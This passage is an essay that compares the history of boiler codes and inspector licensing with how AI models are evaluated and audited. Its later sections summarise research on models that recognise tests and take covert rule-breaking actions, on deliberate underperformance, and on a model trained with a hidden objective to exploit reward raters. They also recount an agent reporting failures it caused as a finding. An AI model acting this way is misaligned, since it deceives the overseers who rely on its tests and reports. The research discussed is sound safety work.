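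The last condition probably did the most for safety. HSB had refused to insure bad boilers since the 1860s, but owners could keep running them uninsured, and nobody had to tell the state. Under the order, the commission would receive a list of the boilers that most needed attention. The order also made an insurer's refusal more serious for the owner, because a state inspector was likely to visit next.

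Insurers held three of the 19 seats on the groups that advised on these orders, two of them for HSB. The exemption was good for their business because an owner who bought a policy got the compulsory inspection with it. But an insurer that passed a bad boiler to keep a customer could have to pay for an explosion, and the state could take away its inspector's certificate.

The orders gave the same exemption to boilers inspected by cities, counties and companies that employed their own inspectors. A company's own inspector was in a weaker position than an insurer's, because his employer would have to pay for any repairs he ordered and would lose production while the boiler was shut down.

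To get a certificate, an inspector had to pass an examination on how to build, install, run, maintain and repair boilers, and on California's rules. Anyone who failed could try again after 90 days or appeal. Certified inspectors had to work only as inspectors, so they could not, for example, both sell boilers and approve them. The commission could revoke a certificate for cause, but the inspector could demand a hearing first.

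An employer could bring about the same result without a hearing, because the commission had to annul an inspector's certificate when his job ended. He could renew it within a year without another examination, but only if someone hired him as an inspector again. The rule was probably meant to stop former employees from selling certificates on their own account. It also let a company that disliked its inspector's findings end both his job and his right to inspect.

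The orders took effect on 1 January 1917, and the commission issued its first certificate of competency the same day.

### How the code spread

According to the Industrial Commission of Wisconsin's *Boiler and Unfired Pressure Vessel Code* (1956), Wisconsin adopted its first boiler code on 14 December 1914 and put it into force on 18 January 1915, about four weeks before ASME's committee submitted its report. On 29 November 1915 the state amended the code "in many material respects" to bring it closer to ASME's. Wisconsin was changing its own rules less than a year after adopting them, which is good evidence that officials valued uniformity for its own sake.

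The New York State Industrial Commission's *Rules for the construction, installation, inspection and maintenance of steam boilers* (1917) took effect in two stages. Paragraphs 378 to 409 and some administrative rules applied from 1 July 1917, and the other paragraphs from 1 January 1918. The numbering appears to follow the 1914 code, where paragraphs 378 to 409 deal with boilers already in use. If so, New York dealt with old boilers first and gave makers six more months to prepare for the rules on new ones.

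The American Uniform Boiler Law Society campaigned for other states to do the same. Its chairman, C. E. Gorton, had advised the code committee on behalf of the makers of steel heating boilers, so the trade was involved in the campaign. Boiler makers had asked for state laws throughout the 1890s and failed. Gorton's society had a finished code to offer, and in states like Wisconsin and California a commission could adopt it without sending the details to the legislature. Farmers still resisted, and California's 1917 orders exempted boilers used only in agriculture. Those boilers are not among the exemptions Cook lists for the 1925 edition.

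No complete count of adopting states by year seems to exist, but Cook's records give a minimum for about 1921. At least seven of the 48 states (California, Missouri, New Jersey, New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin) used the ASME code for new boilers, as did Detroit. Massachusetts kept its own rules. Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota and Rhode Island had joined the chief inspectors' national association, so they presumably had boiler laws of some kind. That makes at least 12 states with boiler rules.

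The other states took much longer. A member of the Maine Legislature introduced *An Act to Create a Board of Boiler Rules* in February 1925. Alaska's boiler law dates from 1955 and Alabama's from 2000, according to *NB-370, National Board Synopsis*, the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' guide to boiler laws by jurisdiction. By 2024, according to ASME, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province had adopted parts of the code by law.

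### Keeping the same code the same

States that adopted the same code could still interpret it differently, and boiler makers would then have to design for each state again. In June 1915, within months of publishing the code, ASME set up a procedure for interpreting it. In October 1916 it formed a conference committee made up only of people appointed by states and cities that had adopted the code or were about to. State officials had no seats of their own on the committee that wrote the code, so the conference committee gave them a way to raise objections without rewriting the rules at home.

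States' rules could also differ if they adopted different editions of the code. California's 1917 orders reprinted the 1914 edition in full, and the state did not revise them until 1925. In the meantime, ASME published new rules for miniature and heating boilers. The 1925 orders referred to the code instead of reprinting it, and the state sold a special edition of ASME's 1924 rules.

Maine tried to avoid the problem by tying its rules to ASME's future decisions. A later bill in the Maine Legislature required the state's board to conform "as nearly as practicable" to the code, including amendments and interpretations approved by ASME's council. This kept Maine's rules up to date but let a private society change them. John Parker, the Philadelphia engineer, had objected to much the same thing in 1914.

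States still differ in which edition of the code they enforce. In the National Board's guide, last updated for both states in 2022, Alabama enforced the 2017 edition and Alaska the 2013 edition. A maker who builds to the latest edition will usually satisfy older ones too, but newer rules sometimes permit less steel than older ones required.

### One examination for inspectors

California's orders left a problem for boilers made in other states. A certified inspector had to examine each boiler before installation, and the best time to do that was during construction. But the builder might be in Pennsylvania, and the inspector's California certificate didn't count if the next boiler in the shop was going to New Jersey. If every state set its own examination, an inspector at a busy shop would have to take one for each state the firm sold to.

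Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, proposed a solution in June 1919 and worked out plans with three other chief inspectors. On 2 December he and six others founded what became the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. According to the Board's *Our First 100 Years*, they wanted full power to set uniform qualifications and examinations for inspectors in all states. ASME's chronology puts the founding in February 1919, but the Board's account is more detailed and probably correct.

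Myers described the aim as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp." He called the Board "the enforcement body" of ASME's code committee. The Board had no legal powers of its own, but each member did as the chief inspector of a state, county or city. Cook lists 15 founding jurisdictions: eight states, six cities and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

The Board held its first general meeting in Detroit on 2–4 February 1921, at the same time as a meeting of ASME's code committee. ASME had already agreed to let the Board appoint a member to that committee, and Myers took the seat. R. L. Hemingway, who had served on California's San Francisco advisory group and was the state's first chief inspector, became the Board's vice-chairman. That year the Board issued its first inspectors' licences, which it calls commissions. According to Brennan, 338 inspectors held commissions by 1924.

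States kept issuing their own certificates. California's 1925 orders required a score of 75 percent on the National Board's examination, so the state still issued the certificate but no longer set the test. In 1956, Wisconsin required inspectors at boiler shops to hold both a National Board commission and a state certificate. Alaska now gives its own commission to an insurer's inspector who has a certificate from another state that has adopted the ASME code. The inspector applies with a copy of his papers and pays $50. He still needs a document for each state, but he does not have to prove his competence again each time.

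Similar checks on the inspectors' employers came much later. ASME has required the companies that employ code inspectors to hold its accreditation since 1992 for nuclear work and 1997 for boilers and pressure vessels.

### A file that followed the boiler

The Board's 1921 constitution also let makers register their boilers and file a data report on each one. The report records the boiler's build date, materials and design details, with signed statements from the maker and the inspector. The maker paid a fee ranging from 25 cents for the smallest boilers to $3 for those above 500 horsepower. If the example boiler has 1,500 square feet of heating surface, it counts as 150 horsepower at the Board's rate of 10 square feet per horsepower, and registering it would have cost $1.

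Suppose a firm in Ohio built the example boiler in 1922 and sold it to a mill in California. An inspector with a National Board commission would have watched the work in the shop and signed the data report, and the firm would have stamped the boiler with its National Board number. The California inspector could look up the number and learn the thickness of the plates, the strength of the steel and the layout of the seam. He might not need any brickwork taken down to measure the rivets. He would still go inside the boiler, because the Ohio report would not cover damage in transit or later corrosion.

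The file was also useful if the mill later sold the boiler. With proof that the boiler met the code's rules for new construction, its limit stayed at 112 psi after the sale instead of dropping to 102. The buyer and the seller both wanted the higher figure, so the inspector had good reason to prefer a record made years earlier, before anyone knew about the sale.

Engineered Systems' *Data Reports* describes the Board's collection as the only central store of these records, and notes that a boiler can outlast both its maker and the inspector who approved it. The Board's records are less complete after a boiler leaves the shop, because nobody has to report repairs to the Board. Brennan reports that by 1924 makers had stamped 20,000 boilers with National Board numbers, and 75 makers could register them. By its centenary, the Board held about 59 million reports.

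### Did explosions become rarer?

Explosion counts exist for some years before the code, mostly from HSB, but there seems to be no comparable yearly series for the decades after it. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (March 1881) gives HSB's figures for 1880, which include 555 injuries. Sawmills and woodworking shops had 47 of that year's explosions, more than any other class.

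| Period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Figures from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1880 | 170 | 259 | HSB |
| 1889 | 180 | 304 | HSB |
| 1886–1896, average | About 200 | Not given | Meier |
| Early 1900s | 300–400 | 400–500 | Cook |

Explosions roughly doubled between the 1880s and the early 1900s, while insurers were inspecting more boilers every year. Factories were also installing more boilers, so the increase does not show that inspection failed. HSB's inspectors saw 9,204 boilers in November 1889 and, by Cook's figures, made 393,900 inspections in 1920, or about 33,000 a month. The explosion rate per boiler may well have fallen, but nobody knew how many boilers there were.

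The closest later figure covers a different category. Cook puts all serious boiler accidents in the early 1900s at 13,000 to 14,000 a year, of which only about one in forty was a violent explosion. ACHR News' *Maintaining Boilers for Safety* reports more than 21,000 accidents to boilers and pressure vessels in the United States from 1990 to about 1999, or a little over 2,000 a year. The modern count includes many tanks and other non-boiler vessels, and the country had far more equipment by then. A large fall in accidents is therefore very likely, but definitions and reporting have changed too much to measure it.

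Excess pressure, often from a tampered safety valve, had caused about a fifth of the explosions that Marten could explain. In a later ten-year National Board review of American incidents, reprinted in ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*, safety relief valve problems were the least common kind in every category of equipment. This is consistent with the code's valve rules and the capacity tests that began in 1935 having worked, although automatic burner controls would also have reduced how often the valves had to open.

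The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors later stopped publishing its annual incident report and focused on counting the violations inspectors found. Its director said the accident figures might have been far worse if inspectors had not found nearly 100,000 violations in two years. That may be true, but violation counts, like HSB's old defect counts, cannot show how many accidents would have happened otherwise.

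### The code and the other causes

The code could not have had much effect in its first few years, because its stricter rules applied to new boilers and old ones could run for decades. HSB's records are consistent with a slow start. About 18 percent of the defects its inspectors found before 1888 were dangerous. From 1888 through 1920 the share was about 10 percent, so most of the improvement came before the code. In Fitch's yearly totals, the share rose from 9.6 percent in 1906 to 12.3 percent in 1915 and was 10.8 percent in 1920. Inspectors may also have changed what they called dangerous.

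Several other changes made boilers safer or reduced their number.

| Change | When it came | Reason to doubt that it explains everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steel plate instead of wrought iron | Before 1900 | Explosions were more numerous in the early 1900s than before |
| Water-tube boilers, which divide the water among small tubes | Before 1900 | Seven exploded together at a St. Louis traction company in 1903 |
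| Butt joints instead of lap seams | Before 1900, but compulsory on larger new boilers under the 1914 code | Lap-seam boilers already in use could keep running |
| Electricity bought from power stations | Stations opened before 1900 | By 1916 it had had no serious effect on boiler insurance |
| Welded drums checked by X-ray | 1930s | Too late to account for any improvement before then |

Builders had adopted steel and water-tube boilers before the code existed, so it contributed little to either change. The shift to butt joints is harder to attribute to one cause. Good makers already used them, but in states that adopted the code, competitors could no longer undercut those makers with larger lap-seam boilers. Restricting lap seams was probably the code's clearest direct contribution, since inspectors could not reliably find cracks in them.

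Purchased electricity may have mattered more than any rule about boiler plates. A small shop that bought an electric motor could scrap its boiler, and small boilers in places like sawmills were often the worst kept. Fitch wrote that electricity would probably become a very large factor in boiler insurance. He also described owners replacing three 125-horsepower boilers with one of 400 or 500 horsepower. Larger plants could afford trained engineers, though an explosion at one could do more damage.

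Welding removed the riveted seam and the rivet holes that weakened it. The code also had some part in this, since buyers had little reason to trust a new kind of joint until somebody had set rules for testing it. Brennan lists the first X-ray examination of a welded drum and the first drum certified under the code among the advances of the 1930s.

Locomotives provide a rough test of inspection without the ASME code, because federal inspection of them began in 1911 and ASME published no locomotive rules until 1921. Fitch reported that locomotive explosions had noticeably decreased in the year or two before he wrote. He gave no figures and the period was short, but his trade, insurance, had little to gain from the claim because railroads mostly did not insure these boilers. His report suggests that compulsory inspection could reduce explosions before a common construction code existed.

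Fitch also expected the new compensation laws to make employers more careful, since they now had to pay when workers were hurt. California's boiler orders came from the same act that set up its compensation system, so both began to affect employers there at almost the same time.

ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code "outstanding", but doesn't compare it with the record of equipment built to other rules. A researcher could do this by comparing states that adopted the code early with those that waited. Alabama had no state boiler law until 2000, for example, while Ohio had used ASME's rules since about 1916. The comparison might understate the code's effect, because Alabama's owners could buy stamped boilers from other states and insurers inspected many of them anyway. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

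## Whether AI tests and internal measurements give readings others can repeat

An inspector in California could use a boiler test from Ohio because 168 psi of water pressure meant the same thing in both states. People who decide whether an AI model is safe to release rely mainly on evaluations, in which a tester gives the model tasks or situations and scores what it does by a fixed rule. As of December 2026, these tests are good at showing that one model can do more than another. They are much worse at producing a score that a second tester would also get, and there is no agreement on what should follow from most scores.

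### How an evaluation produces a score

APEX-Agents tests how well AI does office work. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, each task has written instructions, a simulated workplace with many irrelevant files, and a grading rubric listing the points a good answer must cover. Bankers, consultants and lawyers created the tasks, and reviewers then used language models to make them harder. Epoch AI thinks it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from real work.

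The tester connects the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run programs, open files and work through many steps. The tester then limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may use and starts the run. A program, a person or another AI model grades the result, and the score is usually an average over all the tasks.

A model's output is partly random, so it can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, normally gives each model ten attempts at every task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also compares models with human experts on some tests. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent on its biology questions and 48 percent on its chemistry questions, so a model that scores 50 percent on either set does better than the experts.

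### Luck and tools

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Breaking into it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A model that succeeds anywhere from 7 to 65 percent of the time could plausibly produce that result.

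AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The success rate seems to have doubled from 3 of 10, but the difference could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes were divided between them at random, the newer one would have had six or more about 18 percent of the time. Both versions were also called Claude Mythos Preview, so the name doesn't identify which version was tested, whereas a boiler's serial number identified the boiler.

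Luck is the easiest of these problems to fix, because a tester can run more attempts. With about 80, they could estimate a 30 percent success rate to within 10 percentage points.

The scaffold is a harder problem. AISI used SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, to compare models in a basic scaffold with models in the best scaffold outside developers had built. In late 2024 the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the test had become too easy. A low score can therefore mean a weak model or a weak scaffold, and testers can't be sure that a better scaffold won't soon appear.

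Test results can also depend on how a prompt is written. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing a prompt's formatting, but not its meaning, moved one small model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Today's models are probably much less sensitive to formatting, but two testers still need to use the same prompt to compare results.

### The Zero Energy range

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. The models started with a computer on the network but no passwords, and had to take administrative control of the research section. Unlike The Last Ones, the network had no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's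 *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed 12 times in a row only about once in 20 tries, so luck cannot explain much of GPT-6.2 Astra's result.

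However, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfigured router in the test network let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. This made the test easier than AISI intended, by an unknown amount. The fault affects the comparison between models less than the absolute result, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

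AISI listed several other reasons why the test was easier than a real attack:

- It had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack.
- One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

AISI also said the result might be too low, because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could have improved its performance.

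A boiler inspector could correct a reading for a known error, such as the extra pressure from the water above a low-hung gauge. No similar correction exists for the effect of a misconfigured router on a success rate, so AISI would have to repair the router and run the test again. Another twelve runs would cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per run.

An outsider would find AISI's tests much harder to repeat, because AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. ASME could make hydrostatic tests easier to repeat by printing the whole procedure, since knowing it didn't help a weak boiler pass. But if a tester publishes the tasks in an AI evaluation, they may end up in the next model's training data. That model could then score well from memory, which would invalidate the result.

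Some testers get around this by publishing their procedure and changing the tasks. The analyst firm Signal65 generates a new environment for every run of its test of office agents, keeps the answer key where the model cannot reach it, and grades the output with a program instead of another AI model. A second tester who followed the procedure would not give exactly the same tasks, so the repeat would be more like breaking another specimen from the same steel plate, which steel buyers accepted.

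The token limit affects the result too. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could do reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, its estimate was eight months. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8 times at the earlier rate and 5.9 times at the later one, so someone planning defences would have had to roughly double their forecast. The February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many, so that limit would have cut it off long before it finished.

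### Different tests of the same ability

Two gauges on one boiler should agree to within a few psi, but tests of the same ability in the same AI model can give very different results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives results from the company's own tests, including FrontierCyber, in which models try to attack real software and hardware. The table also includes the Zero Energy results, and the score that OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* for another hacking test, ExploitBench.

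| Test of hacking ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Not given | 100% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every test that both took, so a buyer can tell which is the better hacker. But a regulator who wants to know how good GPT-6 Astra is could quote anything from 0 to 100 percent. The difficulty labels are also doubtful, because both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The labels presumably reflect what people find hard.

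Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges "at least once". This measure is reasonable if the concern is an attacker who can keep trying, but it doesn't show how often the model fails. A model with a 30 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 97 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

### Checking the instrument

A steam gauge could not register pressure beyond the end of its dial, and several AI tests are now close to their maximum scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. Even a much more capable model could hardly score higher on either.

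Other tests have faults that nobody can see from the score. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced Epoch's latest reviews of eight tests that AI developers quote. Epoch marked one as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four. The sample is small, and Epoch may have picked tests it already doubted. Even so, a boiler inspector who checked eight gauges and could vouch for only one would have stopped using the others.

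Testers also revise the scale. Epoch combines many tests into a single figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, two points behind GPT-6 Astra, while *The Epoch Brief* puts Fable 5.1 at 166. The change is as large as the gap between the two leading models. Another index shifted more. In *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), from the French comparison site Le Recul, Fable 5.1 beats GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on an outdated version of that index, and they tie at 53 on the current one. There are good reasons to replace tests that have become too easy, but doing so can change what a score means, whereas a pound per square inch stayed the same when gauge makers changed a dial.

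Engineers could settle an argument about gauges with a dead-weight tester. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably to give a model a real job and have people judge its work as they would an employee's. Epoch tried this with 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing a graphic and planning a research project. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. The paper called this a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

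Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. A top score on the index therefore did not mean a model could do the job, much as the Pittsfield gauge passed in the shop but failed on the pipe.

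This doesn't prove that the index is wrong. Epoch has few tasks, and they come from one small research group with its own preferences about charts. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, though they thought it poor at software engineering. An employer who wanted a model for chip design would be right to give their result more weight than Epoch's. An average over many kinds of work therefore seems to predict performance on any one kind rather badly.

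Developers increasingly use AI to run experiments on AI, which could reduce the cost of this testing but also introduces new errors. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

### Perplexity as a gauge

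In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a simpler measurement, perplexity, for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a model that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, instead.

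Perplexity has some of the advantages of a steam gauge. Measuring it requires no scaffold or grader, and the same model and text give practically the same number every time. Models also do not appear close to the best possible score. Developers could agree not to go below a given perplexity until they can understand and monitor models well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but thought that loss had three drawbacks as a limit. One is that it reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code, and most of the ability it adds does not affect the loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026),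 a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, reproduces some of the figures, with ability measured on a version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Loss | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but ranks third in ability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same prediction loss, but their ability scores were 130, 133 and 140. Prediction loss is therefore an incomplete measure of ability. The old steamboat rule was incomplete in a similar way because it left out the strength of the seam.

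Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among models whose files anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the best models' ability did overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thought this far from certain. Companies that could no longer improve prediction would probably also put more effort into reinforcement learning. This is another of Kaplan's objections, because he thinks that could be more dangerous.

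Kaplan's remaining objection is that a developer can change the loss by altering the training setup or the format of the test. Suppose a tenth of the test text consists of stock phrases that a model predicts perfectly. Leaving them out raises the average loss by 11 percent without any change to the model. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in the table is only 3 percent. Under a limit, a developer would want the loss to look high, just as a boiler owner who wanted more pressure would have liked a gauge that read low. Making a model look worse at prediction is also easier than making it look better.

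Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not figures. Measuring loss on an agreed text would make the figures comparable, but developers could train on the text if they knew what it was. An outside body could keep it secret and run the measurement, provided the companies let it use their unfinished models. Kaplan's figures for the older models support his criticism of OpenAI's measure, though he might be expected to find fault with it because Anthropic competes with OpenAI. He wants developers to track several measurements together, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

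### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a boiler, an AI model can often guess that it is being tested, because test tasks tend to be tidier than real requests and sometimes resemble published ones. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this by asking models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and records of model activity from 61 sources. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for chance. Models have become far more capable since then, so the human figure is unlikely to be a ceiling now.

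There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) studied covert actions, such as a model breaking a rule and hiding it. After extra training, the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across a wide range of test situations, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be taking a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they believed the situation was real. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models getting better at spotting tests.

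An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, a problem boiler inspectors never faced, and this affects the two main kinds of AI test differently. In tests of what a model can do, success is hard to fake. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have taken over the Zero Energy network without the ability to do it. Failure is weaker evidence, because a model might hold back. AISI found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but it had seen no sign of them doing so unprompted in models released up to October 2025. In tests of how a model will choose to behave, even a perfect result is open to doubt, because a model that behaves well only under test would get the same result as one that always behaves well.

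Testers can make tasks more realistic or look for misbehaviour in records of real use. Both help, but the better a model is at noticing small inconsistencies, the harder it is to fool. Testers also can't easily prove that a test has fooled the model.

### Looking inside the model

Hartford's inspectors went inside boilers because the water test missed too much. Interpretability researchers similarly try to work out what an AI model is doing from its internal activity instead of its output. If that worked reliably, it would matter less whether a model could tell when it was being tested.

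One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that researchers train to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. They then read the text that activates each feature and try to give it a meaning, such as French words or flattery. One way to test whether the tool is repeatable is to train it twice on the same model and data, changing only the random starting numbers, and compare the features. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). For one large autoencoder on a version of Meta's Llama 3 model, the two trainings shared only 30 percent of their features.

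If two inspectors had looked inside the same boiler and agreed on only 30 percent of the defects, they would not have persuaded its owner to pay for repairs. The comparison with autoencoders is a little unfair, because two different sets of features can both usefully describe the same activity in a model, and some older types of autoencoder were more consistent. But an auditor's report that a model has no feature for deception is weaker evidence than it seems, since another training of the same tool might have found one.

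A blind trial is a better test of whether these methods find anything important. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated raters that score models during training, then gave it to four teams who knew nothing about this objective. Three teams, which had access to the model's internals and training data, found it. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

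This is encouraging, but the successful teams also searched the training data and tried to provoke the model into revealing itself, so the result does not show how well interpretability works alone. The trial also used a single model with a planted objective, so it could not show how often teams would wrongly flag a model without one. That rate matters a great deal when hidden goals are rare. Suppose one model in twenty had a hidden goal, and an audit caught three-quarters of those and wrongly flagged one in ten of the rest. Only 28 percent of the flagged models would have a hidden goal, and developers would soon learn to ignore the audit's findings.

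### From a reading to a decision

Under the code, the example boiler's measurements gave a pressure limit of 112 psi, so an owner who ran it at 120 psi was breaking the rule. AI developers write their rules mostly in words. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The rule gives no number for "many", and engineers could disagree about what counts as well protected.

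OpenAI acted on the rule anyway. A forthcoming Astra model did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level, so it increased its testing of safeguards and security. Responding to doubt with more caution is a sensible way to use an imprecise measurement, but it leaves the decision with the company. A less worried developer could rule out the Critical level from the same scores.

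There is no agreed pass mark for the safeguards either. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests of attempts to get round them, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for disallowed hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had a separate 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of getting through at least once in eight attempts would be about even. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. But whether 91.5 percent is enough depends on what one successful request could do, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

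Judgement plays an even larger part when the question is broad. The nonprofit evaluator METR used internal evidence to examine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. To protect confidential information, Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot repeat the reasoning.

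The most important difference is that nobody has measured an AI model's breaking load. The code's safety factor of 5 was meaningful because steelworkers had pulled apart a piece of every plate to find its strength. AI models have no agreed unit of load, and nobody can stage the disaster people fear most to see where it starts. The danger also depends on who is using the model and who is defending the real network, so a model that takes over Zero Energy in every run is not five times as dangerous as one that does so in a fifth of them.

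Steel also began to stretch at about half its breaking load, which gave some warning. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, so a limit set anywhere between those two results would have given no warning.

A defender of AI testing could fairly reply that the boiler rules were empirical too. The committee couldn't derive the factor of 5, and the code worked anyway. A rough limit can settle disputes if everyone accepts it, and it would be wrong to demand more theory of AI testers than of boiler makers.

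But the boiler rules rested on a long record of similar boilers. Marten could collect more than a thousand explosions, and HSB's inspectors saw thousands of boilers a month, many of which ran for decades with little change. Each explosion was a local disaster that left wreckage to examine. There are few leading AI models, and developers replace them within months. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A similar record of common, minor failures could build up quickly, because more than a billion people use these systems. But a record of rare catastrophes would require them to happen, which everyone wants to avoid.

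Thresholds already work for some narrow abilities, where people can check the score against something outside the test. AISI grades the laboratory instructions that models write on a scale of 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the instructions lack at least one essential component and would fail. AI models do the grading, but AISI also validated the scores by having people carry out some of the instructions in a real laboratory, which is the closest thing in AI testing to comparing a gauge with a known pressure.

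Epoch expects an AI model to meet every requirement it would set for an employee before handing the model a task. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the evaluation and Epoch partly automated it. Like an insurer, Epoch would bear the consequences of bad charts.

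## Who could inspect AI systems and accept each other's results

Epoch judges models for its own use, so nobody else has to accept its conclusions. Deciding whether a model is safe for everyone requires an inspector that developers, customers, insurers and governments all recognise. Boiler inspectors began to gain that recognition around 1921, when the National Board issued its first licences and began registering boilers. As of December 2026, AI has a few skilled evaluators, each working on terms it negotiated with the developer.

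### Access to the developers

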